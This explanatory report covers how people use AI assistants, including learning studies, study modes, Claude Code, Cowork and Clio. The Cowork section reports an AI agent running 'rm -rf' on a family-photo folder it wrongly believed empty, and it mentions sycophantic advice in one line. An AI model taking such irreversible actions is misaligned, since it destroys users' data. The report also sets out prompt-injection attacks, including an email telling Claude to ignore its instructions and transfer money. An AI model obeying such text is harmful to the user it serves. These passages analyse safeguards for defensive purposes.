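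Heavy use does not seem to explain the drop, since people who increased their use of Claude reported a slight rise in capability. But the study had no comparison group without Claude, and fewer than a third of the original participants answered twice. Young adults might have felt less capable in September for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a poor job market. People whose lives are in order may also find it easier to use any technology deliberately, which could explain the link with deliberate use.

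A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that ordinary use has a social downside. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became slightly less lonely and met more people in person, and the reduction in loneliness was still present two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical work, not for company. Without it, some asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from the assistant.

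### People who cannot reach a professional

Anthropic found that some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. It also found many high-stakes questions about immigration, infant care, medication doses and credit card debt. Anthropic did not report how many users lacked access to a professional, and transcripts show this only when the user mentions it.

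In December 2025, Anthropic interviewed tens of thousands of users in 159 countries. One of them, an American freelancer quoted in *What 81,000 people want from AI*, said that Claude had pieced together their medical history and led them to a correct diagnosis after more than nine years of wrong ones. This is a considerable benefit, and a rule against answering medical questions might have prevented it. But a company that interviews its own users is likely to hear from satisfied ones, and one success doesn't show how many other people Claude misled.

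The benefit of an assistant's advice depends on what the person would have done without it. A tenant who would have missed the deadline for replying to an eviction notice can gain a great deal from an adequate answer. A developer that compares its assistant only with professionals will therefore underestimate its value to people who have no professional to ask.

Those people are also the most exposed to Claude's mistakes, because they have nobody to check the answer. In the sensitive conversations it studied, Anthropic found that Claude appropriately acknowledged its limits and recommended human help. That recommendation may be correct but useless to a user who has just said they cannot afford a doctor. Claude could do more by naming a free clinic or explaining which symptoms cannot wait, but errors in more specific advice can do more damage.

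The case for a substantive answer is strongest when a person can check the advice or reverse the decision. A plan for paying off debts is mostly arithmetic, so the borrower can check it, and can change it next month. A wrong dose for an infant may do harm before anyone notices. Relationship advice falls somewhere in between, since the user can ignore it but may not be able to take back a message sent because of it. It was also the subject on which Claude gave the most sycophantic answers.

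Reliance is hard to judge because a person with no therapist who talks to Claude every evening may be getting the only support available, or may be putting off a call to a friend. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, including from family, friends, professionals and digital sources, but the others may have had support without mentioning it. Anthropic plans to write evaluations for high-stakes subjects, with particular attention to people with no other support. It also proposes to interview people after they receive guidance, because a transcript ends before they act on the advice.

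## How students and teachers use assistants that were not built for schools

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview" on 30 November 2022, and by 5 December more than a million people had registered. OpenAI was not selling the assistant to schools, but two years earlier its researchers had listed fraudulent essays among the possible misuses of GPT-3. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, teachers quickly asked whether students would use AI to cheat, to learn, or just to finish their homework faster.

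For some time, nobody outside the companies could say much about which of these was happening. Igor Chirikov, a higher education researcher at UC Berkeley, told Kapoor, who reported on his research for the university, that ChatGPT had been "a big shock" to students and faculty. In spring 2024, his team surveyed more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public universities about their use of AI, including whether they used it to cheat. *Science* published the results in May 2026.

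### A tenth of ChatGPT's messages

Using OpenAI's conversation data, Chatterji and colleagues classified 10.2% of ChatGPT messages as requests for tutoring or teaching, more than twice the share for computer programming. At June 2025 volume, that would be about 270 million messages a day. The number rises and falls with the school year, so many of these messages probably come from students rather than adults learning for pleasure.

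The full share for education may well be higher. The researchers excluded users who gave their age as under 18 and users of the separate plan OpenAI sells to universities. They also sorted messages by the kind of help requested, so a student's request for a finished essay would probably count under writing, and a pasted-in sum might count under mathematical calculation.

Education Week (2026) reports that in a Pew survey of American teenagers, 48% said they had used AI for research, 43% for solving maths problems and 35% for editing their own writing. One in ten said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. These figures are self-reported, and some teenagers may have understated how much they relied on AI.

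Drew Bent, who leads Anthropic's education work, said in the podcast interview *Claude for Education* that in late 2024 the company examined how people around the world were using Claude. Coding was the most common use, but two of the top four uses were educational. Bent said the technology "wasn't built for educational purposes", and that a company whose product millions of people use this way has to study that use before it can improve it. Anthropic published one study of students and another of educators in 2025.

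### What university students asked Claude

Anthropic's *How University Students Use Claude*, published in April 2025, started with a million conversations from accounts with university email addresses. Filtering for those that looked like students' academic work left 574,740 from an 18-day period, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*. About 39% involved creating or improving educational content and about 34% involved technical explanations or problem solving, according to Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching*.

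Anthropic also sorted the conversations by whether the student wanted a problem solved or content produced, and by whether they asked for it directly or worked towards it with Claude over several messages. Each of the four combinations accounted for between 23% and 29% of conversations. Direct requests made up about 47% in total. They included requests to answer multiple-choice questions on machine learning and to reword business texts so that plagiarism detectors would miss them.

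The level of the work surprised Bent, who had taught high school maths. Teachers often use Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering facts through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating something new. Bent was used to helping students work up from the bottom, but Claude was working mostly near the top. When Anthropic applied the taxonomy to Claude's side of the conversations, it found Claude creating in 39.8% of them, analysing in 30.2% and remembering in only 1.8%.

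An economics lecturer found this more worrying than the direct requests. In *Anthropic on how university students are using generative AI* (2025), the lecturer said they had thought essays and other demanding assignments could still identify the best students, because AI was weaker at such work. The lecturer suggested an explanation from trade theory. Even if an assistant is better than a student at everything, the student gains most by handing over the tasks where the assistant's advantage is greatest, which may be the demanding ones.

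The percentages describe what Claude did, so they don't show that students had stopped thinking. A program that produces text will often be "creating" something, even if it is only a list of revision questions. Students can also look up facts elsewhere, so they may bring fewer factual questions to Claude. The finding is better evidence that making an assignment difficult no longer prevents students from having an AI assistant do it.

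Anthropic's sample leaned heavily towards early adopters. Computer science students made up more than a third of it but only 5.4% of American students. *Students in Advanced Computational Fields Are Accelerated Early Adapters of Generative AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports a survey at the Technion in Israel in which 16% of first-year students in computing-related fields said they used generative AI constantly, compared with 43% of fourth-years. In other sciences and engineering, the figure rose only from 15% to 21%. Anthropic's results may therefore describe habits that most students had not yet formed.

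### One request with two possible purposes

Suppose a student types "Solve this probability problem and explain each step." She may want to find her mistake after trying the problem twice and getting an answer that differs from the textbook's. Another student may send the same message an hour before the problem is due and copy the solution without reading it. Claude could give both the same reply, making the two transcripts identical.

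To tell them apart, a researcher would have to know what each student had done beforehand, what the teacher allowed, and what the student did with the answer. Bent said Anthropic devised its categories partly because it could not see whether a question came from homework, exam revision or private study. The purpose is clear in a few requests, such as those about plagiarism detectors, but not in most.

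The number of messages is not a reliable guide either. A student may need to ask only one direct question about a concept before going back to work, or may use a long conversation to extract a complete homework solution one line at a time. Anthropic acknowledged both possibilities and gave the example of homework problems "with explanations", where Claude may still do most of the thinking.

Counting cases of cheating can be the wrong aim. In Fortune (2026), a professor of school psychology who had surveyed teachers and administrators argued that schools should also ask whether there is evidence that students learned. Transcripts of students' chats with an assistant can't provide that evidence, so someone has to test the students without it.

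### Simulations and grading

Most of the early debate was about students, but teachers were using assistants too. About 30% of higher education instructors surveyed by the consulting firm Tyton Partners said they used generative AI daily or weekly in 2025, up from 4% in spring 2023, according to WBHM's *Research, curriculum and grading*.

For its second study, Anthropic looked for tasks specific to educators, such as writing a syllabus, in conversations from accounts with higher-education email addresses. It found about 74,000 such conversations over 11 days in May and June 2025. Of these, 57% involved developing curricula, 13% academic research and 7% assessing students. These shares cover only the conversations that the filter recognised as teaching work, about 1.5% of those from the addresses. It would have missed a professor who asked Claude to explain an unfamiliar idea. The study also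 left out school teachers.

Bent told WBHM that one of the more surprising findings was that professors were making interactive simulations, such as web-based games that illustrate a concept. They used Artifacts, a feature that lets Claude build a small working program that the user can try and share. One professor at Northeastern University said that custom simulations had taken too much time to make before but were now possible.

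Anthropic matched the conversations to a US government list of the tasks involved in teaching jobs. It would have been hard to predict from such a list that chemistry lecturers wanted to write their own software, because few had done so before.

Some teachers unexpectedly left grading to Claude. Anthropic distinguished augmentation, where a person and Claude work on a task together, from automation, where the person hands it over. University teaching, including preparing materials, was 77.4% augmentation. In the category that included grading, 48.9% of conversations were automation, which Anthropic called concerning. Only managing finances and fundraising had a higher share of automation.

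Yet 22 Northeastern faculty members whom Anthropic surveyed rated grading as the task AI did worst. One had tried using a model to grade papers, found it "simply not good enough", and added that students were paying for a professor's time. These were early adopters at one university, so they may differ from the professors who delegated grading to Claude. It is also unclear whether students ever received Claude's marks, since professors might have used them only to check their own.

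Marc Watkins, who studies AI in higher education at the University of Mississippi, feared a "nightmare scenario" in which students use AI to write papers and teachers use it to grade them. He thinks automating feedback devalues the relationship between professor and student, so he would object even if the grades were accurate.

### Teachers preferred the general chatbot

Developers can build a separate tool for each task they know teachers do, such as planning lessons. SchoolAI, a company that sells AI to schools, offered nine specialised assistants, including one for grading essays and one for curriculum advice, alongside a general chatbot called Coteacher.

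*Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, a Stanford brief by Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues, reports which assistants teachers chose on a platform that offered several. It covers 4,422 teachers who used the platform on more than one day and started 15,643 chat threads in October 2024. Coteacher attracted 74% of these teachers, and no specialised assistant attracted more than 12%. Of the teachers who started more than one thread, 84% used the same chatbot for all of them.

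Coteacher was the default, so some teachers may never have looked at the other tools. It may also have suited them better, because they often changed subject partway through a chat, for instance from a lesson activity to the needs of weaker readers and then to an email for parents. When they moved on from assessment, the next topic was curriculum and content 45.5% of the time. With specialised tools, they would have had to stop and choose another one at each step. The essay grader did have a clear use. Its threads had a median of 10 messages, probably because teachers submitted one student's work after another.

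Correctly predicting the tasks was therefore not enough to predict which product teachers would want. SchoolAI later combined several functions in a single workspace.

### The experiment in Turkey

The best-known test of how an ordinary chatbot affects learning took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes the randomised trial, which involved nearly a thousand students in about fifty maths classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, together covering about 15% of the term's maths.

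In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and finally sat an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

The groups differed only in what they had for practice. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 with instructions to act as a tutor. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and chat window. For GPT Tutor, teachers supplied the correct solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes, and the researchers instructed the model to give hints without revealing the answer.

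The table gives average scores out of 100. Each score in the two assistant rows is the average of the classes without AI plus the estimated effect, which is adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and its safeguards prevented a similar drop in exam scores. However, students who had practised with GPT Tutor did no better on the exam, which they took without help, than those who had used a textbook.

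The 17% estimate of the harm is imprecise. Given the standard errors, the loss could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points out of 100. For GPT Tutor, the plausible range is from a 3-point loss to a 2-point gain, so a large benefit is unlikely.

Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the damage. Students might have learned mistakes from GPT Base, or they might have relied on it instead of thinking through the problems themselves. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it this ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Most of its errors were in reasoning, not arithmetic.

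The researchers then compared problems by how often GPT Base reasoned wrongly on them. Where it often did, students' practice scores were much lower, so many students were evidently copying what it gave them. But those reasoning errors made little difference to scores on the matching exam questions, where students should have done worst if they had absorbed the faulty methods. The researchers concluded that the harm came mainly from students relying on GPT Base to do the work for them. The evidence fits this explanation but is not conclusive. Once the researchers allowed for the errors, the remaining harm was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and arithmetic errors may also have done some damage.

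Students misjudged the tools' effects. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. Both versions narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice but not on the exam.

GPT Tutor both had the correct solutions and withheld them, so the trial cannot show which safeguard did more. This matters in practice because a developer can easily tell a model to give hints but cannot supply a teacher's solution to every problem a student might paste in.

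### The same pattern in millions of maths problems

Four sessions at one school may not be representative, but a June 2026 paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, draws on much more data. Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, worked with researchers at McGraw Hill on records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million users a year. According to FutureEd, they compared word problems with graphing problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a graphing problem takes a screenshot, and the student still has to redraw the graph in ALEKS.

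Before ChatGPT, there was no such difference between word problems and graphs to exploit. From early 2023, students spent less and less time on word problems but about as much as before on graphs. By late 2025, time per word problem had fallen 31% among high school students and 27% among college students, but had hardly changed among fifth graders.

Many colleges let new students practise maths in ALEKS, an online learning program, and retake a placement test. After ChatGPT's release, students got more word problems right in unsupervised practice, but their success rate on supervised tests fell from about 80% to about 60%. Their results on graphing problems did not fall.

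The researchers could not see whether students had a chatbot open. A general decline in maths would have affected graph problems as well. A decline in reading might hurt word problems and spare graph problems, but it would not explain why students did better on word problems when unsupervised. Use of AI is by far the most likely explanation, and GPT Base produced the same combination of better practice results and worse exam results in Turkey.

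### When AI help improves learning

Other studies found that AI can help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people across four areas of maths. Participants received help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. They also improved more than those with the tutors' help, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

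Two differences help explain the contrast with Turkey. In this experiment the comparison group had no help, whereas the Turkish students had their textbooks and notes. ChatGPT had also written the material in advance, so students had something like a good answer section and could not ask ChatGPT to do the next problem.

Studies from 2026 have mostly examined how teachers can structure the use of AI. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* examines disadvantaged students who had an AI mentor. The researchers barred the mentor from giving answers and had it focus on strategy and reflection. They concluded that it helped students manage their own learning, which matters but is not the same as doing better in exams. They also called for longer follow-up.

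*From tool to scaffold* describes writing classes for Saudi learners of English. Students logged how they used AI, followed a routine for checking its output, and had lessons on avoiding over-reliance. They reported relying on AI moderately and checking its output often. The researchers warned that without this structure the risk of superficial learning would be much higher. Students in Turkey misjudged their own learning, so these self-reports deserve some caution.

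A better model alone does not seem to help students learn more. The 2026 meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning between platforms, or between GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4, though it may have included too few studies to detect a modest difference. The result makes sense if learning depends mostly on students doing the work themselves, because a more capable assistant can also do more of it for them.

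### Study modes

AI companies responded with modes that make an assistant behave more like a tutor. Anthropic announced Claude's learning mode in April 2025 as part of a version for universities. Claude might ask "How would you approach this problem?" instead of giving a solution, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Launches Claude for Education* (2025). It also points out the principle behind a problem and offers templates for outlines and study guides. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that in this mode Claude "will not just write an essay for you" but will ask where the student is confused.

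OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. It asks what the student already knows, gives hints, explains in steps and checks understanding along the way. Google added Guided Learning to its assistant, Gemini, in August. Guided Learning also works step by step, and it adds pictures, videos and quizzes.

Companies can produce this behaviour by training a model on good teaching, as Google did with LearnLM, a model for education that it later merged into Gemini. They can also add instructions to the system prompt, much as the researchers did for GPT Tutor. Bent told Sarlin that instructions play a key part in all these modes. Instructions are quick to write and change, but the underlying model still tends to answer questions at length. Sarlin found that the assistants talked too much even in learning modes. Bent, a tutor for over a decade, thinks a good tutor talks for perhaps 20% of a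 session.

These modes resemble GPT Tutor, but no teacher has given them the solutions. That mattered a great deal when GPT-4 got half the problems wrong. It matters less with current models, which make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but the modes still lack the teachers' notes on common errors.

The idea came partly from students. Bent remembered a focus group of college students who were worried about "brain rot" and may have been the first to use the term "learning mode". Some students had already built their own version by writing long instructions that made Claude tutor them by asking questions. Bent put their share at about 5%, but said he was just throwing out a number. The new mode let everyone else do the same by pressing a button.

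The companies have said much more about how these modes work than about how many students turn them on. The little evidence available suggests that students can want such a mode without using it. FutureEd cites a RAND survey in which students worried that AI was weakening their critical thinking, even as more of them reported using it for schoolwork. In Turkey, students with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer, though they could have asked for hints.

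There is also little evidence that the commercial modes improve learning. The closest available evidence is the GPT Tutor result, which suggests that they would do less harm but not necessarily any good. Meanwhile, more products have arrived. Chalkbeat's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Teachers* (2026) describes a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the classroom. Anthropic plans to evaluate Claude for Teachers in Detroit's public schools by studying its effects on teachers' wellbeing and practice, which alone would not show whether pupils learn more.

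### Whether it matters that students can switch the mode off

A student who wants only the answer can leave study mode or open a different assistant in another tab. The students in the Turkish trial could not, because a teacher and another member of staff were in the room to make sure they used only the assigned program. The safeguard tested in the trial would therefore probably have a smaller effect at home.

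The mode may still help students who want to learn but struggle to keep at it. Bent described someone finishing an assignment late at night who will take the easy way if the tool offers one. Such a student might turn the mode on early in the evening and leave it on. But this only works if students can tell when they need the mode, and those who learned less with GPT Base did not notice that they had.

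Companies could make the mode harder to leave, but not every user needs it. Bent said that a teacher who wants a first draft of a syllabus has no use for a Socratic dialogue. Even at Harvard, which gave students wider access to Claude in 2026, students use it for extracurricular projects and personal tasks as well as coursework, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Students Put Expanded Claude Access to Use in Classes, Personal Projects* (2026). To impose the mode only on homework, Claude would have to recognise homework, and a request for a worked solution often looks the same whoever sends it.

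Schools have more control over assessment than over software. When someone supervised the test, students in the ALEKS data spent as long on word problems as they ever had. Supervised exams show more accurately what students know, but they do not guarantee that students will practise properly beforehand. The placement tests had consequences and the Turkish exams counted towards grades, but students in both cases still relied on AI during practice and did worse as a result.

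Some teachers are changing their assignments. One Northeastern professor, after receiving too many AI-written papers, vowed to "never again assign a traditional research paper". When a student complained that Claude and ChatGPT were useless for the weekly homework, the professor took it as a compliment. Anthropic noted that teachers have to keep redesigning assignments as models improve. Students also need to master the basics that an assistant does easily, or they won't be able to judge its work on anything harder.

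Stanford researcher Denise Pope told the university's Graduate School of Education that students often cheat because they are struggling, have too much homework or see an assignment as busywork. She expects helping them feel engaged and respected to reduce cheating more than being strict about AI would. If she is right, the students most likely to switch off a study mode are those who already saw little point in the assignment.

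## Claude Code: a programming tool that people used for other work

Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025 to help programmers write and correct software, but its users made it a general-purpose tool. In *Cowork* (2026), which announced a later product, Anthropic said it had expected developers to use Claude Code for coding. They did, but they soon also used it "for almost everything else".

### What Claude Code can do

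Claude Code is an agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as writing answers. It first ran in a terminal, a window where people control a computer by typing commands. The user describes a task, and Claude looks through the files in a folder, runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. It may repeat these steps dozens of times before it finishes.

To fix a fault in a program, Claude has to find the right file, change it, run the program and check that the fault is gone. The same abilities are useful for other work, such as renaming holiday photographs. Willison (2026) wrote in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* that he had long considered Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. He thought it could help with almost any task on a computer if the user knew what they were doing.

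### The uses Anthropic noticed

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, listed some of its unexpected uses in a post quoted by VentureBeat. People were using it to research holidays, build slide decks, clean up their email, cancel subscriptions, recover wedding photos from a hard drive, monitor plants and control an oven. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, adds theatre tickets and tax returns to the list and reports that some of these users had no programming background.

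According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Cowork*, the company's marketing and data teams had started using Claude Code instead of the ordinary chat version of Claude for multi-step work. Anthropic saw the same pattern among its customers.

Cherny gave no numbers, so his list cannot show how common any of these uses was, and it probably favours the odd ones.

### From Claude Code to Cowork

Anthropic responded by building Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who do not program. It took about a week and a half to build and launched on 12 January 2026. Cherny told Nolan it was "just kind of obvious" that Cowork was the next step.

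A person who had never opened a terminal could now click on a tab in Claude's desktop app, choose a folder and describe a job in ordinary language. Claude could then read, change and create files in that folder, for example by turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. Willison gave it a folder of unfinished blog posts and asked which were closest to being ready. Claude listed the recent files, found 46 drafts, ran 44 searches to see which he had already published, and recommended three. He thought the answer was good, though one of the three had already appeared elsewhere and was never meant for his blog.

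Willison concluded that Cowork was essentially Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and some protective isolation already set up. Claire Vo, a software founder quoted in AI Central's *Cowork*, found that it still showed non-technical users too much of its internal process.

Anthropic released Cowork in stages, partly to learn what people would use it for. Subscribers paying at least $100 a month got it first, and those on the $20 plan got it four days later. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Cowork became generally available on 9 April, and on 16 September the company began making Cowork's abilities available in every conversation with Claude. Anthropic's ordinary assistant now supported the uses that had surprised the company when people found them for its programming tool.

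### What people did with Cowork

In July 2026 the company published a study, Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026). An automated system sorted 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May into 20 categories of work. The largest shares were:

| Category | Share of sampled sessions |
|---|---|
| Business processes and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
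| Running and maintaining software systems | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis | 5.8% |

The first two categories make up half the total. They include pulling scattered updates into one report, reconciling spreadsheets and drafting presentations. Anthropic calls this "the work around the work" because many jobs involve it but few people regard it as their main responsibility.

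Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* said that more than 90% of use was not software development. This is true if only the category named "software development" is excluded, but the non-technical share falls to about 84% if running and maintaining software systems also counts as technical.

The study cannot show how much of Claude Code's use had been outside programming. Software development made up a low share of Cowork use partly because Anthropic still offered Claude Code for writing software, so programmers had little reason to do it in Cowork.

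Anthropic also capped the number of sessions it collected per hour, and the average works out to about 2,400. A cap gives too much weight to work done at quiet times. If the cap were 2,400, for example, the sample would include one in ten sessions from an hour with 24,000 sessions, but one in two from an hour with 4,800. The cap also means that the study cannot measure total use or growth.

Another limit is the fixed list of 20 categories. The list has no category for marketing, finance or human resources, and Anthropic thinks this is partly why "business processes" is so large. It would also hide any use that nobody had foreseen, because that use would have to go into an existing category. Finding such uses requires a method that draws its categories from the conversations.

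The labels were also somewhat unstable. The shares had shifted around 11 May, apparently because of a change in Anthropic's labelling system rather than in what people were doing, so Anthropic started the study on that date.

The personal uses on Cherny's list hardly appear in these results, where personal assistance accounted for 3.8% of sessions. However, the sample covered organisations rather than individuals, so it probably missed many personal uses, such as holiday planning.

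### Safeguards for people who can read commands

Claude Code's early safeguards relied on the user's judgement. An older version of its documentation, Anthropic's *How we approach security*, explains that the tool could at first only read files and had to ask before changing one or running a command. The user was "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval".

That is reasonable to ask of a programmer, who will know that "rm -rf" deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or moving the files to the trash. Someone who has never used a terminal sees only a string of letters, and can either approve the command without understanding it or give up on the task.

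Cherny told Nolan that Anthropic's approach was to test new abilities with technical customers before offering them to everyone. This form of staged release can show whether a tool works, but it is less useful for finding out whether a safeguard will protect people who lack the skill the safeguard depends on.

### The deleted photographs

In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, he gave it permission to delete temporary office files. Claude then ran "rm -rf" on a folder it had wrongly identified as empty, which held 15 years of family photographs. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* reports that Claude admitted the mistake, and that Davidov recovered the photographs only after Apple's support staff told him how to restore an earlier backup.

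The account comes from Davidov, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* treats it as an allegation. If the account is accurate, being able to read commands might not have helped much. Landymore describes Davidov as a developer, but he had approved a harmless-sounding purpose, and the damage came from how Claude carried it out.

Nolan had reported in January that Anthropic had recently added deletion protection after another user accidentally lost files. It is unclear whether that protection failed in Davidov's case or allowed the deletion because he had given permission to delete temporary files.

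Cowork now must get explicit permission before it permanently deletes anything, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. A user who has never opened a terminal can understand the request. But if Claude wrongly believes a folder is empty, it may also misdescribe the deletion in its request. The protection does not apply when Claude operates the computer by clicking and typing on the screen, an ability Anthropic added in March.

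### Instructions hidden in documents

Cowork can also do harm through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the assistant will read. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to summarise their email, which includes a message telling Claude to ignore its instructions and transfer $1,000.

Such an attack works only if Claude can both read outside material and take actions that harm the user. Office work often requires both abilities, as when someone gives Cowork a folder of contracts from other companies and access to email.

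Two days after Cowork's launch, the security firm PromptArmor documented a way to steal a user's files through hidden instructions. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the attack relied on a flaw in the isolation of Claude's working environment that people had known about before Cowork existed. PromptArmor had not found an actual theft, but the flaw now affected a product meant for people much less likely to have heard of such attacks.

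Anthropic warned users about prompt injection from the start and advised them to watch for "suspicious actions" that might indicate it. Willison gave the company credit for honesty but thought it unfair to expect this of people who do not program. Anthropic's safety guide still includes the advice, but it now also tells users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command". It suggests they instead check whether Claude is opening files or websites they never mentioned, which requires no programming knowledge.

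Anthropic has shifted more of the checking from users to its own systems. Programs scan incoming material for hidden instructions, and Claude runs code in an isolated environment, first on the user's computer and now on Anthropic's servers. Isolation protects the rest of the computer, but not a folder or email account that the user has connected. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk of attack remains and still holds users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf.

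### Programmers were not checking carefully either

Claude Code relied on users to judge the commands it asked to run. Some of its new users could not do this, and later evidence suggests that relying on programmers to do it had never been very safe either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the tool's permission requests. This alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

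In a test by Anthropic, as summarised by Hyrax, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a classifier caught 937 (89%). People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, presumably because they had got used to clicking "approve". In ordinary use, people rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they seem to pay much more attention to a description of a whole task than to its individual commands.

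In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans. Its current documentation says a separate model "reviews actions instead of you". Judging by the test results, this is a large improvement, though the classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands. The results also don't show how well it would handle a case like Davidov's, where deleting the folder would have been fine if Claude had been right about its contents.

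### OpenAI's Codex

Codex, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has a similar history. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study led by OpenAI, describes it as originally designed for software development. People now also use it to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate work.

Non-developers have been the fastest-growing group of Codex users. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that their number rose 137-fold on individual accounts and 189-fold on organisations' accounts from August 2025 to early June 2026. Growth this large is only possible from a very small base. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers made up about 20% of more than 5 million weekly users by June.

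The growth figures may also be too high. Johnston and colleagues labelled each user by what they had mostly used Codex for in the 30 days before 11 June 2026, and seem to have applied that label to earlier months. Anyone who tried Codex in August and gave up would have no label and be missing from the starting figure. This would inflate the growth figures for both developers and non-developers, but more for non-developers if they were quicker to give up.

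Software work remained the largest use of Codex in every group studied. But OpenAI kept programmers and office workers in one product while Anthropic built a second one, so this doesn't mean Codex has spread less than Claude Code. The Next Web reports that OpenAI adapted Codex by adding tools for particular jobs and connections to 62 business applications. Codex users were still a small minority of OpenAI's customers. Among those who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% of individual users and 17.3% of organisations' users had used Codex.

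### Whether this was an unknown unknown

Some of the individual uses, such as those involving ovens, were probably unknown unknowns, but the general ability behind them was not. In Platformer's interview *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny said the tool began as a small experiment to learn how Anthropic's API worked. He put it in a terminal so he wouldn't have to build an interface. When he asked what music he was listening to, Claude surprised him by writing a short script to open his music player and find out.

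Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, had seen it do something other than software development before it was a product. Anthropic made it a coding tool because the company wanted one, partly to improve its models and partly to study safety. Cherny uses the term "product overhang" for when a model can already do something but no product lets people use it that way.

Many people didn't realize Claude Code could do more than programming because of its name and terminal interface. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, reports that both had put non-developers off. Anthropic built Cowork quickly, which also suggests that most of what these people needed already existed.

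But a better interface may not be the whole explanation. Cherny also credited Claude Opus 4.5, a model released less than two months before Cowork, which may have made some of these jobs practical for the first time. OpenAI's own staff knew what Codex was and could use it without limits, yet in January 2026 the company's lawyers and recruiters hardly used it. The desktop app OpenAI launched in February was evidently not enough on its own, because in early April Codex still produced only about 20% of the AI output in such departments. Within a month its share had reached roughly 75%. OpenAI was running training sessions and improving the tool during this period, and the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

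Anthropic could hardly have tested Claude Code on every job people would give it, but it did not need to know those jobs to ask what would happen when the person approving a command could not understand that command. Its own marketing staff already used the tool and could have helped answer that question.

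## Clio: searching conversations for uses nobody predicted

The tests that developers run before a release, like the categories that Anthropic wrote beforehand for Cowork, cannot reveal a use that nobody thought of. A developer who evaluates a model's medical advice learns nothing about people who ask it to interpret their dreams. Red-teamers have more freedom, but they can only try the attacks that occur to them.

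Anthropic's Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", groups real conversations by similarity and then describes the groups. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain that they designed it to help analysts discover risks and applications they didn't know to look for. If enough people ask about dreams, for example, their conversations form a group that an analyst can see, even if nobody predicted that use.

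### One conversation, step by step

In an invented example, Ruth, who keeps bees near Ludlow, pastes a month of hive weights into Claude and asks whether the colony is about to swarm. She gets an answer after a few more questions.

Clio first extracts attributes of the conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. A program counts the messages, and a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the original version) reads the transcript and answers set questions, such as which language it is in and what the user wanted. Anthropic tells the model to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so its answer to the second question might be "The user asked for help using hive weights to predict swarming", with no mention of Ruth or Ludlow.

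Another model then turns this summary into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar vectors even if they share few words, so the vector for Ruth's summary would be close to the vector for a summary about bees leaving their box.

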